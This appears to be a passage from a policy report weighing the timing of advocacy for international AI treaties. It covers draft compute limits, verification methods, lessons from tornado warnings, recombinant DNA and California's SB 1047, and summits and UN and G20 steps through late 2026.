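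The case for less research is also weaker for treaties than for national laws. A government can order a company in its own country to accept an audit, but it needs an agreement to send auditors into a rival's data centres. Somebody has to find out what auditors could realistically check under such an agreement.

### Preparing without pushing

One reader suggested that advocates instead prepare legislation, discuss it with politicians and wait for a crisis to make them want it. Green-Lowe replied that this had been the Center for AI Policy's main strategy all along.

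Preparation of this kind can help as much as starting talks early. Suppose advocates have seven years. If talks start immediately and have a 10 percent chance of success each year, the overall chance is 52 percent. If advocates instead spend the first three years preparing, four years of talks give the same overall chance, provided the preparation raises the yearly chance to about 17 percent. Nobody can measure whether it would, but preparation should at least provoke less opposition than a public campaign.

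The most complete draft treaty so far came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop such systems from being built, possibly for decades. It limits the amount of calculation that developers may use to train a model:

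- Below 10²² operations, they need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

The draft also bans research that would get round these limits, and forbids anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. The H100 was a leading AI chip of the time, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The institute wants measures to be ready for when governments have the political will, and proposes stages that would lead up to the full treaty. It also argues against waiting, because an agreement will become harder to check as chips spread and developers need fewer of them. The same changes could make the draft out of date. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, had already used about four times the proposed limit, and better methods will let developers build more capable systems below it.

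*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty, which would require less of governments at the start than an immediate ban. Developers of the largest models would have to let public AI safety institutes test them during training. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause that model's development. A government that doubts the danger could accept this treaty more easily than a ban because it would expect never to have to order a pause.

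But states would then have to agree on who decides, and on what evidence. The British institute has cautioned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. One way to prepare is to start from the result that would convince policymakers and design a test that could produce it, an idea the proposal takes from the researcher Luca Righetti. Such a test could be a controlled trial of whether an AI system helps untrained people make a biological weapon.

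Researchers have not settled the basic numbers either. The proposals reviewed in the paper would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Meanwhile, governments could already require security audits and make cloud companies report who uses their computers. They could also collect reports of harm caused by AI. According to the paper, these reports are crucial because people may support a treaty only after seeing concrete harm.

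Drafting the text of a rule early may not save much time by itself. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee produced a detailed plan for atomic energy in ten weeks, but the plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not want it enough. Verification methods are harder to develop quickly, and the lack of a good one held up the nuclear test-ban talks for years.

The conditional-treaty paper ranks the ways to check compliance with an AI agreement by feasibility. Customs and financial records come first, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices built into the chips. The easiest methods also reveal the least. Customs records may show where chips went, but not what anyone is doing with them. Devices in the chips could reveal more, but they need further research, and governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

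This work would be useful even if governments rejected both treaties, because almost any binding limit on frontier AI would require them to know where the chips are. Engineers can therefore start working on ways to locate chips before anyone knows what the limit will be.

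## How can early advocacy do harm?

A public campaign for rules can do damage, though engineering research on how to locate chips is unlikely to provoke anyone. Campaigners may lose credibility if the harm they predict is slow to arrive. They may win a badly aimed rule that is hard to repeal, or provoke opponents who stay organised for the next fight. They may also persuade governments to act on the wrong problem. There is good evidence for some of these harms, but others are still mostly conjecture.

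### Predicting harm too soon

Suppose advocates persuaded many politicians in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, but AI that dangerous was still twenty years away. By 2028, the public would have seen many benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had spoken up might look foolish. As the danger approached, advocates would have to convince people who remembered that the first warning had seemed wrong.

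This would be less of a problem if AI kept doing impressive things in the meantime, because the subject would still seem important. So far it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely program four years ago and now produce most of the software written at the leading AI companies. But people who find AI useful every day may become less willing to believe it is dangerous.

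OpenAI gave sceptics an early example in February 2019, when it warned that people could use language models to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It had built GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. Because of these risks, it released the model in stages and didn't publish the full version until November. Many researchers dismissed the staged release as odd marketing or an offence against academic openness.

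Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use was probably churning out low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. Clark thinks OpenAI went wrong by imagining what an equally skilled but malicious company would do. Few such organisations exist, and misuse became common only once the technology was very easy to use.

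Clark also suspects that holding GPT-2 back made more people copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Other groups soon built similar models, including Salesforce's CTRL, but researchers often copy striking results, so his explanation is a guess.

There is also little evidence that the premature warning about a weak model did lasting damage to OpenAI's credibility. Governments still listened to the same people about stronger models. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous, OpenAI's head testified to the United States Senate and Clark briefed the United Nations Security Council.

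In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2024) describes a more recent case. Advocates had told policymakers that AI could help terrorists make pathogens, and some policymakers came away thinking the danger was more urgent than it was. The advocates lost credibility when studies suggested that the models of the time gave little help. Leicht does not measure this loss, but it is plausible. However, the warning may have been only a year or two early. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

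Waiting also has a risk, which Clark discussed again in *Import AI 405* in March 2025. Clark had so far recommended only "no regret" actions, such as building up independent testing of AI models, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. Clark admitted that these would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in 2026 or 2027. But stronger actions, such as mandatory testing before release or dramatic public demonstrations of misuse, could backfire if the forecast of an early arrival was wrong. Clark compared this danger to Chicken Little's claim that the sky was falling, and did not say whether waiting or acting early was riskier.

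### Do false alarms reduce trust?

Tornado warnings are a useful comparison for early advocacy, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the country with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people, other things being equal. False alarms increased deaths by roughly as much as longer notice reduced them. The weather service therefore could not have reduced casualties by catching more tornadoes if that also meant issuing more false alarms.

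The survey evidence is less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents would take shelter. Residents knew little about the true rate and overestimated the accuracy of warnings. People who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to act. But *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found in another regional survey that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action.

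Data on deaths are better evidence than what people say they would do. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model does not account for. The false-alarm effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

How confidently someone speaks may matter as much as whether they turn out to be right. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues ran a randomised trial that asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group heard that the vaccine was 60 percent effective. The other heard that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40 percent.

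The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the bad news, trust was 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group that had heard the confident version, a fairly small effect. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in that group. However, the trial involved a promise that proved too optimistic, whereas advocates of AI rules are more likely to be accused of being too gloomy.

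Advocates could protect their credibility by admitting how unsure they are, but fewer people may hear them. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than other forecasters did. The public may therefore hear mostly the confident warnings, and scientists could lose the public's trust over predictions that other people made.

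None of these studies tested a warning about a disaster that might be decades away. A tornado warning is over within hours, and everyone can see whether a tornado came. Many warnings about AI have no date, so opponents can call them false long before anyone can check.

### Rules that are hard to undo

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and takes the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons seriously. But in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that ambitious rules would be premature because nobody knows enough about the technology or its economics. He said that "regulation invites path dependency," meaning that early choices limit later ones. Governments might, for example, guard against AI systems escaping human control when the greater danger was a few companies becoming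 too powerful. If the rules also made it harder to publish models for anyone to use, they could strengthen those companies.

Clark made a similar argument in 2024, calling policy a ratchet because governments rarely give up powers. Clark was wary of licences for AI developers, and of new agencies that might hold back AI as the American nuclear regulator appears to have held back reactors. The GPT-2 episode supports part of this argument. By Clark's deliberately generous estimates, training a model like GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later. A rule meant to keep such models from most people would soon have been unenforceable, and would have restricted a technology that turned out to be fairly harmless.

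Ball and Clark object to some early rules but not all. Ball opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024 but supported a milder one in 2025, partly because new models that reason step by step had impressed him. Clark has always wanted governments to measure what AI systems can do, which OpenAI also recommended in its GPT-2 announcement.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. It thought detailed laws would probably impose pointless work and miss the worst risks, as its own voluntary safety policy sometimes had. Amodei warns that when requirements are fixed, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95 percent of the effort. A law is also much harder to change than a company's own policy.

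Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now says that the risks are clearly here, mainly because the company's Mythos Preview model showed how much AI could help with cyberattacks. The company wants independent testers to check powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It also wants the government to be able to block models that fail.

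This is a reasonable way to handle the Collingridge dilemma, but it delays regulation. Amodei worries that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology. If Anthropic was right to wait for evidence, it should have expected that delay. The proposal also uses computing power to decide which models need testing, and Ball expects such thresholds to work less well over time.

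Clark and Amodei have a financial interest in the timing. Anthropic was already publishing safety plans when it backed laws requiring them, so those laws required little new work from it. Mandatory testing would be more of a burden, but it would also apply to rivals, and a large company could afford it more easily than a new one. Anthropic says it will put substantial money behind its proposals. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it would be more convincing if their employer did not sell the models. Ball has a stake too, because he helped write the policy he defends.

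### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists once tried to restrict their own work early. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The technique was less than two years old and had harmed nobody, but they worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might infect people.

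About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. These rules came less than two years after the first call for a pause.

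The rules proved stricter than necessary. The harms the scientists feared did not appear, and tests suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria were much safer than they had thought. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The early caution delayed some research but did not hold the technology back for long, since American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter.

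This is a good counterexample to Clark's ratchet, because a false alarm led to rules and officials loosened them within a few years. But they could do so because the rules were NIH guidelines, not laws. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s, but none passed. If one had become law, the NIH could not have relaxed it alone.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Many of the people who had asked for limits were doing the research themselves, so they quickly learned that the research was safer than they had feared and wanted the limits eased. The NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. AI companies do not depend on a public agency for money, and they disagree about how dangerous their work is much more than those researchers did.

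### Can national guidelines replace a treaty?

Britain set up its own system for reviewing DNA experiments in 1976, and many other countries followed the British or the American example. Scientists in much of the world therefore worked under similar rules without a treaty. States first adopted a treaty on modified organisms in 2000, and it deals mainly with moving them across borders.

Treaties can be much harder to loosen. The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs put cannabis in its strictest category, where it stayed until December 2020, when the responsible United Nations commission voted 27 to 25 to remove it. The same convention required states to end the chewing of coca leaf, a traditional practice in Bolivia. Bolivia proposed an amendment in 2009, but the United States and other countries objected. Bolivia then had to leave the convention and rejoin in 2013 with an exception for itself.

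States could avoid some of this harm by including an expiry date in a treaty, or by letting members adjust its technical limits, as the Montreal Protocol does. They could also try a rule at home before making it permanent. Amodei proposes something similar, in which a group of democracies would adopt compatible rules and other countries could join later.

National guidelines work less well when a country expects to gain by ignoring them. University laboratories had little to gain from handling bacteria carelessly. But while scientists were discussing safety at Asilomar, the Soviet Union was secretly starting to use the new genetic techniques to develop weapons. Guidelines for civilian laboratories could not prevent this, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, did not. National rules could probably cover much of the ordinary safety work on AI, but they would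 do little about a government that thought it was in a race, and the group Amodei proposes would at first leave out China and deny it advanced chips.

### Opponents who stay organised

Critics of early advocacy cite California's SB 1047 most often. The 2024 bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did investors and some academics. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

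Leicht thought the fight had left advocates worse off. Many opponents kept fighting the bill even after its supporters made large concessions. By the end, the opponents knew each other and had worked out which arguments to use, so Leicht expected them to be more effective next time. A law against future harm is also easy to attack, because companies bear the costs at once and nobody's life gets noticeably better for years. Leicht doubted that two years of campaigning across the United States and Europe had made strong safety laws much more likely by 2028.

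Some later events fit this prediction. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. But AI companies were becoming much richer and several states were considering new laws, so the industry would probably have organised even without SB 1047.

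The next bill did not go as Leicht expected. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it one year after vetoing SB 1047, and New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. The failed bill may have made SB 53 look moderate, or Wiener might have been able to pass SB 53 in 2024 if he had started with it. The backlash did not prevent a second attempt, but the resulting law is much weaker than SB 1047.

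There is therefore evidence that early advocacy provokes organised opposition, but not that it lastingly reduces the chance of good rules. An early start would have to cut the yearly chance of success almost in half to cancel the gain in the earlier example, and nobody has measured an effect close to that size. In treaty talks, however, one hostile government may be enough to cancel the gain, and under a consensus rule it could do more damage than a dozen hostile companies. Leicht writes that the fight over the European Union's AI Act left France seemingly determined to interfere with safety efforts.

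Leicht would have put more effort into government AI safety institutes, because they gain expertise and make few enemies. The American institute's survival supports this view. It continued under a new name after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Leicht accepts that the case for patience is weaker if AI could become dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters to warn people first.

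### Have the parties divided?

Leicht also warned that advocates' choice of allies could turn AI safety into a party issue, as happened with the Biden order. Voters do not seem to have divided much over it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and write that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the AI Policy Institute's June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute is sympathetic to regulation, and answers to such questions depend heavily on wording.

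Politicians have been less consistent. Party hostility can do real damage to a rule, but the Trump administration's hostility did not last. The administration began by dismantling its predecessor's rules and later tried to limit state laws, but in 2026 it issued an order that Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a greater government role.

### Do radical demands hurt moderate ones?

Some groups want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and others want only testing or transparency. The groups that want a halt might discredit the others by making the whole movement seem extreme, or help them by making testing look modest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both ideas in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change.

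Participants first read about a campaign group whose demands were either moderate or radical, such as ending all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its tactics were also either moderate, such as peaceful marches, or radical, such as damaging property. Participants then read about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The table gives average support in the animal-rights experiment, where higher numbers mean more support.

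| What was radical about the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Its tactics | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| Its demands | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | About 5.1 either way |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a very small effect. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Support for the wider cause did not fall.

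Groups that want to halt AI development differ from moderate groups mostly in what they demand, so these results suggest that they neither help nor hurt the moderates much, though they probably reduce support for themselves. But the participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes a contrast easier to notice, and no one tried to persuade them that the groups were the same, as an industry lobbyist would. The experiments also measured public opinion, whereas a treaty depends more directly on officials.

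### Asking for the wrong thing

Some advocates avoid talking about extinction and ask for rules against more familiar problems, hoping to build on those rules later. Mikhail Samin argued in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that this could make the later rules harder to get. Suppose lawmakers agree to restrict AI until companies stop it from helping people make biological weapons. Once they do, lawmakers will think the problem is solved. Advocates must then explain that they were worried about something else, and ask for new limits on a technology that has just become more profitable.

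Samin also cautioned that a government may take a warning about a powerful technology as a reason to build it first. Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter on the atomic bomb had that effect. Finally, advocates who speak outside their expertise can make mistakes that specialists notice. Samin persuaded one group to change a web page that predicted social collapse from AI hacking, a prediction Samin thought a security expert would have rejected.

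Samin's preferred remedy was to explain the risk of extinction openly. One reader replied that advocates could do this while also asking for modest rules. In the reader's example, which uses invented numbers, there is an 80 percent chance that AI will become dangerous gradually. A modest strategy works half the time in that case and never otherwise, so its overall chance of success is 40 percent. A drastic strategy has a 5 percent chance in either case. The comparison depends entirely on those guesses, but it shows why someone might choose rules that would fail in the worst case.

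Samin later became less sure of the argument. After talking to people who work in policy, Samin accepted that it might be fine to get a meeting by discussing other risks and then raise extinction as well, and added that the post no longer fully represented Samin's views. Ball's position also weakens the argument, since he thinks many measures that would reduce catastrophic risks would also make everyday AI products safer. Advocates would not need to hide their reasons for supporting such measures.

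There is little evidence that talking openly about extinction crowds out other concerns. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people, showing them news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, and the catastrophic headlines did not distract them from the immediate harms.

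People may also be more open to the argument than cautious advocates assume. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard talk on AI risk. Their median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, and there was no comparison group. The second survey took place right after the event, so it can't show whether they would feel misled if the danger was slow to appear.

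## What has followed the public calls for international rules on AI?

Since March 2023, scientists, company leaders and campaigners have made at least five prominent public calls for limits on frontier AI. In that time, governments have held a series of summits, written one regional treaty and set up two United Nations bodies. None of these steps yet limits what a company may build.

The early calls were vague about international rules. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company that July. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement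 that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but it included no specific rules.

Later calls were more demanding. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures urged governments to agree on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or be used for. They wanted these limits working, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

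The most recent of the five came from inside a company, Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems may become able to design and train their own successors without people, a process called recursive self-improvement. Axios covered the paper on 4 June 2026 in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. Favaro and Clark thought the world should have the option to slow or pause development, but noted that the verification systems for earlier treaties took decades to build and warned, "We don't have that long."

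| Date | Public calls | Official steps |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| November 2023 | | Bletchley summit |
| September 2024 | | Council of Europe convention opens for signature; states agree to create a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |
| August 2025 | | General Assembly sets up the panel and the Dialogue |
| September 2025 | Call for red lines by the end of 2026 | |
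| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | |
| June 2026 | *When AI builds itself* | |
| July 2026 | | Panel presents its first report; Dialogue meets |
| September 2026 | | G20 ministers stress national sovereignty |
| November 2026 | | Britain proposes a Manchester Compact |

### The Bletchley summit

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration was not legally binding and set no limits, as Chatham House had expected a week earlier in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023).

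The evidence that the public calls had an influence is stronger for this step than for any other. The British government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech the week before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in full to explain why governments should take the danger seriously. According to the UK government chair's summary, participants at the summit recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

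But Sunak had other reasons to act. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, before the statement was published, and had discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Hiroshima a few days earlier. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the government's concern to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Without ChatGPT, the statement would probably have received much less attention. The calls may better explain why Sunak talked about extinction than why Britain held an AI summit.

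Governments' interest in safety didn't last. The next large summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called an "action" summit. By then, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. The models had improved a great deal since Bletchley, so growing capabilities alone did not keep governments interested. The United States, where a new administration had taken office three weeks before, refused to sign the Paris declaration, and Britain did not sign it either.

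### A treaty that began before the calls

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, but none of the five calls can have started it. According to the compliance website Agentliability, the organisation began formal work in 2019, more than three years before the pause letter. Governments adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

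The convention has been slow to take effect. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, after Albania signed. The European Union ratified on 15 May, almost exactly two years after adoption, according to the Council of Europe. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date for the treaty to bind the Union, so the convention apparently still lacked the ratifications it needed in the middle of June. It needs five, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The Union is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

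More than two and a half years have passed since the convention was adopted. If it still hasn't entered into force, the delay is longer than the median of 1.8 years for the agreements outside intellectual property on KEI's list, but it isn't unusual.

The convention would do little about the dangers described in the five calls, even if every signatory ratified it. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt national security work and choose how to deal with private companies. China has not signed it. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it.

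### Two bodies at the United Nations

The calls are easier to link to the United Nations' work on AI. In June 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that the people who had designed AI were sounding the loudest alarm about it, and that the world should take their comparison with nuclear war seriously. He appointed an advisory body that October. It recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and states agreed to both in September 2024 as part of a wider agreement on digital technology.

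However, Guterres had proposed that wider agreement in 2021, and the governments that approved the new bodies did not all share the campaigners' worries. Before the Dialogue's first session, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group whose top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem to have supported the Dialogue mainly because they wanted a share of the technology and a say in its rules, but nobody can show how many would have voted for it without the warnings.

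The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the first time that all 193 member states had discussed AI in one forum alongside companies and campaign groups. The 40-member scientific panel presented its first report there. It warned that by the time the evidence of harm is clear, it may be too late to act, which is the Collingridge dilemma. It also estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

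The panel's two chairs are both supporters of the red-lines call. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, signed it, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, announced it at the United Nations. But they decided against making any policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the panel's evidence. Advocates who join an official scientific body may therefore have to stop advocating there.

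Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can negotiate a treaty. The panel has a three-year term, and the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting of specialists, where participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download. One speaker thought the United Nations would be most useful as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating institutions that already exist.

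The American government has openly opposed anything stronger. Two days after the red-lines call, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

### The G20 ministers' statement

A year later, the United States had a chance to write that position into an international document through its 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Kratsios and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hosted technology ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to a Reuters report relayed in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

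The G20 (2026) ministers' joint statement called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. It affirmed that consumers would decide which AI models suited them through competition in the market. It mentioned protecting people from risks but not the possibility of losing control of AI. IANS (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying that all 20 countries had agreed and that reaching agreement had been "an enormous amount of work".

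The American government fairly clearly caused this step, since it announced beforehand what it wanted and largely got it. The public calls seem to have had no effect on the text, even though some of the people who signed them took part in the meeting. Sam Altman, who had signed the extinction statement, attended in person, and Musk joined by video.

China accepted the statement but described a different aim. Its vice commerce minister told the meeting that China wanted a global framework with broad support and the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). China is also setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, have signed the agreement to establish it. The United States has gathered partners for a separate group to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The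 rivalry has given governments more forums to choose from, but none yet in which both countries would accept limits.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

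- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These are principles, and the G20 cannot compel its members to follow them, so the compact would most likely be soft law. The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month.

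Burnham said he made his call for global action because conversations with the institute and with company leaders had convinced him that AI might soon be developed with little or no human involvement. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months".

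The institute had set out its concerns in a letter dated 29 November (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Its directors told Burnham that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also gave evidence that AI was already doing much of the research. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

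However, Burnham had the idea before he received the letter. By 22 September, he was already saying that Britain would use its presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that he was then arguing for governments, rather than technology companies, to take the biggest decisions about AI. The November briefing may explain the new urgency and the focus on human control, but not the original decision to seek a deal.

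The Department for Work and Pensions had recently suffered a cyberattack, which may have added to the pressure. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, but he cited it as a reason to strengthen Britain's own defences, not as a reason for the compact.

The government's announcement mentions none of the five public calls, but it describes the same danger as Favaro and Clark's essay, and Burnham had just talked to the head of their company. OpenAI had also published a warning about self-improving AI in December 2025. Company leaders can also warn a prime minister in private, so it is impossible to say how much difference the essay made.

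In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British research institute on international affairs, thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI. But Krasodomski adds that to do this, Britain "needs the US and China on board". An agreement without those two countries would not cover about 90 percent of the largest machines, according to the panel's figures on computing power.

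Getting both will be hard. The United States spent its own presidency arguing against new international bodies, and Britain accepted the sentence on national sovereignty only three months before proposing the compact. China has said it wants a global framework, but the United States may not want one that China has helped to design. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, identifies two further obstacles, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

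In October, the British government was also struggling to agree internally on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). It now plans to seek international agreement before introducing an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the ozone negotiations, national rules on CFCs came first and helped win American producers over to international limits. Britain has few leading AI developers, so a British law might not put the same pressure on American companies, but it would give other governments a working example.

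### The June 2026 essay and its critics

Favaro and Clark argued that a useful pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. They did not ask anyone to stop immediately. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. It could pause alone at once, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mostly change which company was ahead.

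Some readers suspected a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, which investors valued at almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public, though the essay's actual offer was more conditional. The essay also advertises Anthropic's product by reporting that the company's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who saw "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". It also quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who noticed that the latest large investments in AI start-ups were going to companies working on self-improvement.

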